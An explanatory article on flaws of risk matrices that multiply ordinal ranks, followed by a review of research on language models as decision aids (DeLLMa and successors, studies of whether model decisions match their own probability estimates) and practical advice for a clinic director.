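Many organizations assess risks with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rank for likelihood with a rank for severity. Some methods multiply the ranks, including failure mode and effects analysis in engineering, where the product is called a "risk priority number". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that multiplication is undefined on ordinal scales, because the numbers only indicate order.

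The clinic could make the same mistake with its proposals. Suppose it numbers the seven probability bands from 1 to 7, so "unlikely" is 3 and "likely" is 5, and numbers the value bands 1 for under $10,000, 2 for $10,000 to $30,000, and 3 for $30,000 to $100,000. Multiplying these ranks gives A a score of 5 × 2 = 10 and B a score of 3 × 3 = 9, so A ranks higher. But the scores would be the same if A had a 56% chance of gaining $11,000 and B had a 44% chance of gaining $59,000, and then B's expected value would be more than four times A's. If the clinic numbered both scales from 0 instead of 1, both proposals would score 4.

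Multiplying ranks is especially misleading when each step stands for a tenfold increase. A risk with ranks 1 and 5 then has about the same expected loss as one with ranks 3 and 3, but their products are 5 and 9. Adding the ranks gives 6 for both, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original quantities. Krisper describes a car-safety method that adds ranks on logarithmic scales. The sum is still rough, since the expected losses of two risks with the same pair of ranks could differ almost a hundredfold.

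A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order without multiplying any scores. Krisper retells an example from Anthony Cox's 2008 critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably put both in its highest frequency class, then rate the first a medium risk and the second a high one because each spill is larger. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

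Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his proof. For example, a two-by-two matrix might rate a risk "low" if its probability and severity are both below half of the scale, and "medium" if only one is above half. A risk with a 40% chance and a severity of 35 out of 100 has an expected severity of 14 and is rated low. One with a 65% chance and a severity of 10 has an expected severity of 6.5 and is rated medium. If the probability and severity of every risk add up to 75, as in these examples, the matrix ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half right.

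### When simple scoring is good enough

There is a reasonable case for simple scoring when the scores have a track record. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear scores can outperform intuition, but only if their predictions are checked against reality. Most risk matrices have no such record. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concern using data on tainted blood transfusions, still consider matrices useful for prompting discussion and telling high risks from low ones.

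Ranks are enough to choose between two options when one is at least as good as the other in both probability and value. Proposal A is more likely to succeed than C and is worth about the same, so the director can prefer A without arithmetic. When one option is more likely to succeed and the other is worth more, as with A and B, she needs numbers, even if only ranges.

### DeLLMa, a complete system from 2024

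Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built a system that estimates both probabilities and values before it chooses. One of their tests asks which fruit a Californian farmer should plant. The system works in four steps:

1. **List the unknowns.** The model names factors such as the weather and the price of each fruit, with about three possible values for each.
2. **Estimate the probabilities.** The model gives each value one of six labels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fixed table turns the labels into numbers, and a program rescales them so that the values of each factor add up to 1. It treats the factors as independent.
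3. **Estimate the utilities.** A program draws up to 64 random scenarios per fruit, and the model ranks combinations such as "plant apples, drought, apple prices rise". The program fits a Bradley-Terry model to these rankings.
4. **Choose.** The program averages each fruit's utility over its scenarios and picks the highest.

In the farm test, the model used a US government report from September 2021 to choose a fruit, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock test, it chose which share to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell at the end of the month. Each test had 120 problems, each with two to seven options. At its best, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.3% of the farm problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. Random guessing would score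 about 30%.

These results are weaker evidence than 240 problems would suggest. The farm problems cover every possible list of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year, so ranking the seven fruits once is enough to solve them all. The most profitable fruit is the right answer in 63 problems and the second most profitable in another 31, so choosing the first whenever it is listed, and otherwise the second, would score 78%. The stock test has the same weakness because all its problems use the same seven shares in the same month.

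GPT-4 could also have seen the farm outcomes in training, since they are from 2022 and the version tested dates from November 2023. The stock outcomes came after that version, so leakage is less of a concern for GPT-4 in the stock test. Those outcomes came before the release of o1-preview, but it still did little better than guessing on them.

DeLLMa's probabilities seem to have contributed little. Liu and colleagues tested this with an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system. They replaced the probabilities with equal chances for every value of a factor. On the farm problems, with 16 scenarios per fruit, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120. Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer problems right, and Claude 3 got ten fewer. Most of GPT-4's improvement therefore seems to come from comparing specific scenarios, and almost none from the likelihood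 labels. The utilities had some support from human judgments, since GPT-4's preferences agreed with those of the researchers, who acted as judges, on 70.4% of pairs. Two of the judges agreed with each other on 77.5%.

### Successors to DeLLMa

DeLLMa's advantage did not carry over to a newer model. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of DeLLMa with GPT-4o. The two versions scored 27.5% and 44.2% on the farm problems, while GPT-4o scored 50.8% when asked directly.

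Chen, Wang and colleagues' own system lists the attributes of each option, weights them, discards the least important and adds up the rest. With GPT-4o it scored 76.7% on the farm problems and 64.7% on the stock problems. These are DeLLMa's original problems, so they are just as narrow, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, after all the outcomes had occurred. When people checked the system's work, they found the most errors in the step that assigns scores and discards attributes. Chen, Wang and colleagues also warn that early mistakes can carry over into later steps.

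*PlanU* (2025), another successor to DeLLMa, notes that DeLLMa doesn't use feedback from its environment, and focuses on planning where actions have uncertain results. *LAMDA*, also a successor, has a model turn a written problem into an influence diagram, which shows how decisions, uncertain events and values affect one another. Inspecting the diagram before anyone adds numbers could help the director notice a missing factor.

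### Whether the model should make the choice

The director could skip the spreadsheet and ask the assistant which proposal to fund. This is risky if its recommendation doesn't follow from its own estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decisions of six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, followed from the models' own estimates. In one case, a model had to decide whether to support a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

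When the models answered without showing any calculation, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the payoffs also changed their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal sampling noise, although the evidence about the student was the same. Asking for an explicit calculation reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8% for three of the six models. When the researchers withheld some of the costs, the untrained models usually failed to identify what was missing, but training greatly improved this.

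Larger models appear more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. For the most capable models, a single inferred probability per case predicted the answers to other questions well, ranking pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' choices were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. Neither result shows that the probabilities were accurate.

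A language model can estimate probabilities well but choose less well than a program that uses its estimates. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding task with 46 possible states, in which a language model estimated the probability of each move's outcomes. A program that chose every move using these estimates took an average of 29.94 minutes per task, the same as when it used the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves itself, the average was 32.96 minutes, or 32.21 if it reasoned first. Another model, Claude, had written the simulated world, which may have made the probabilities easier to estimate than those in a real clinic.

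A recommendation by itself is also hard to check. If the assistant advises buying the $10,000 backup system, it may be assuming a high chance of attack or a very large loss. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly argues that inferring a model's values from its decisions requires knowing its probabilities.

The director should therefore ask for each probability in a chat that doesn't mention costs or benefits, correct it using her log, and do the multiplication in a spreadsheet. She can ask the assistant separately for its recommendation. If it recommends A when B scores higher in the spreadsheet, she should ask which figure it would change, because its recommendation may reflect a cost that she left out.
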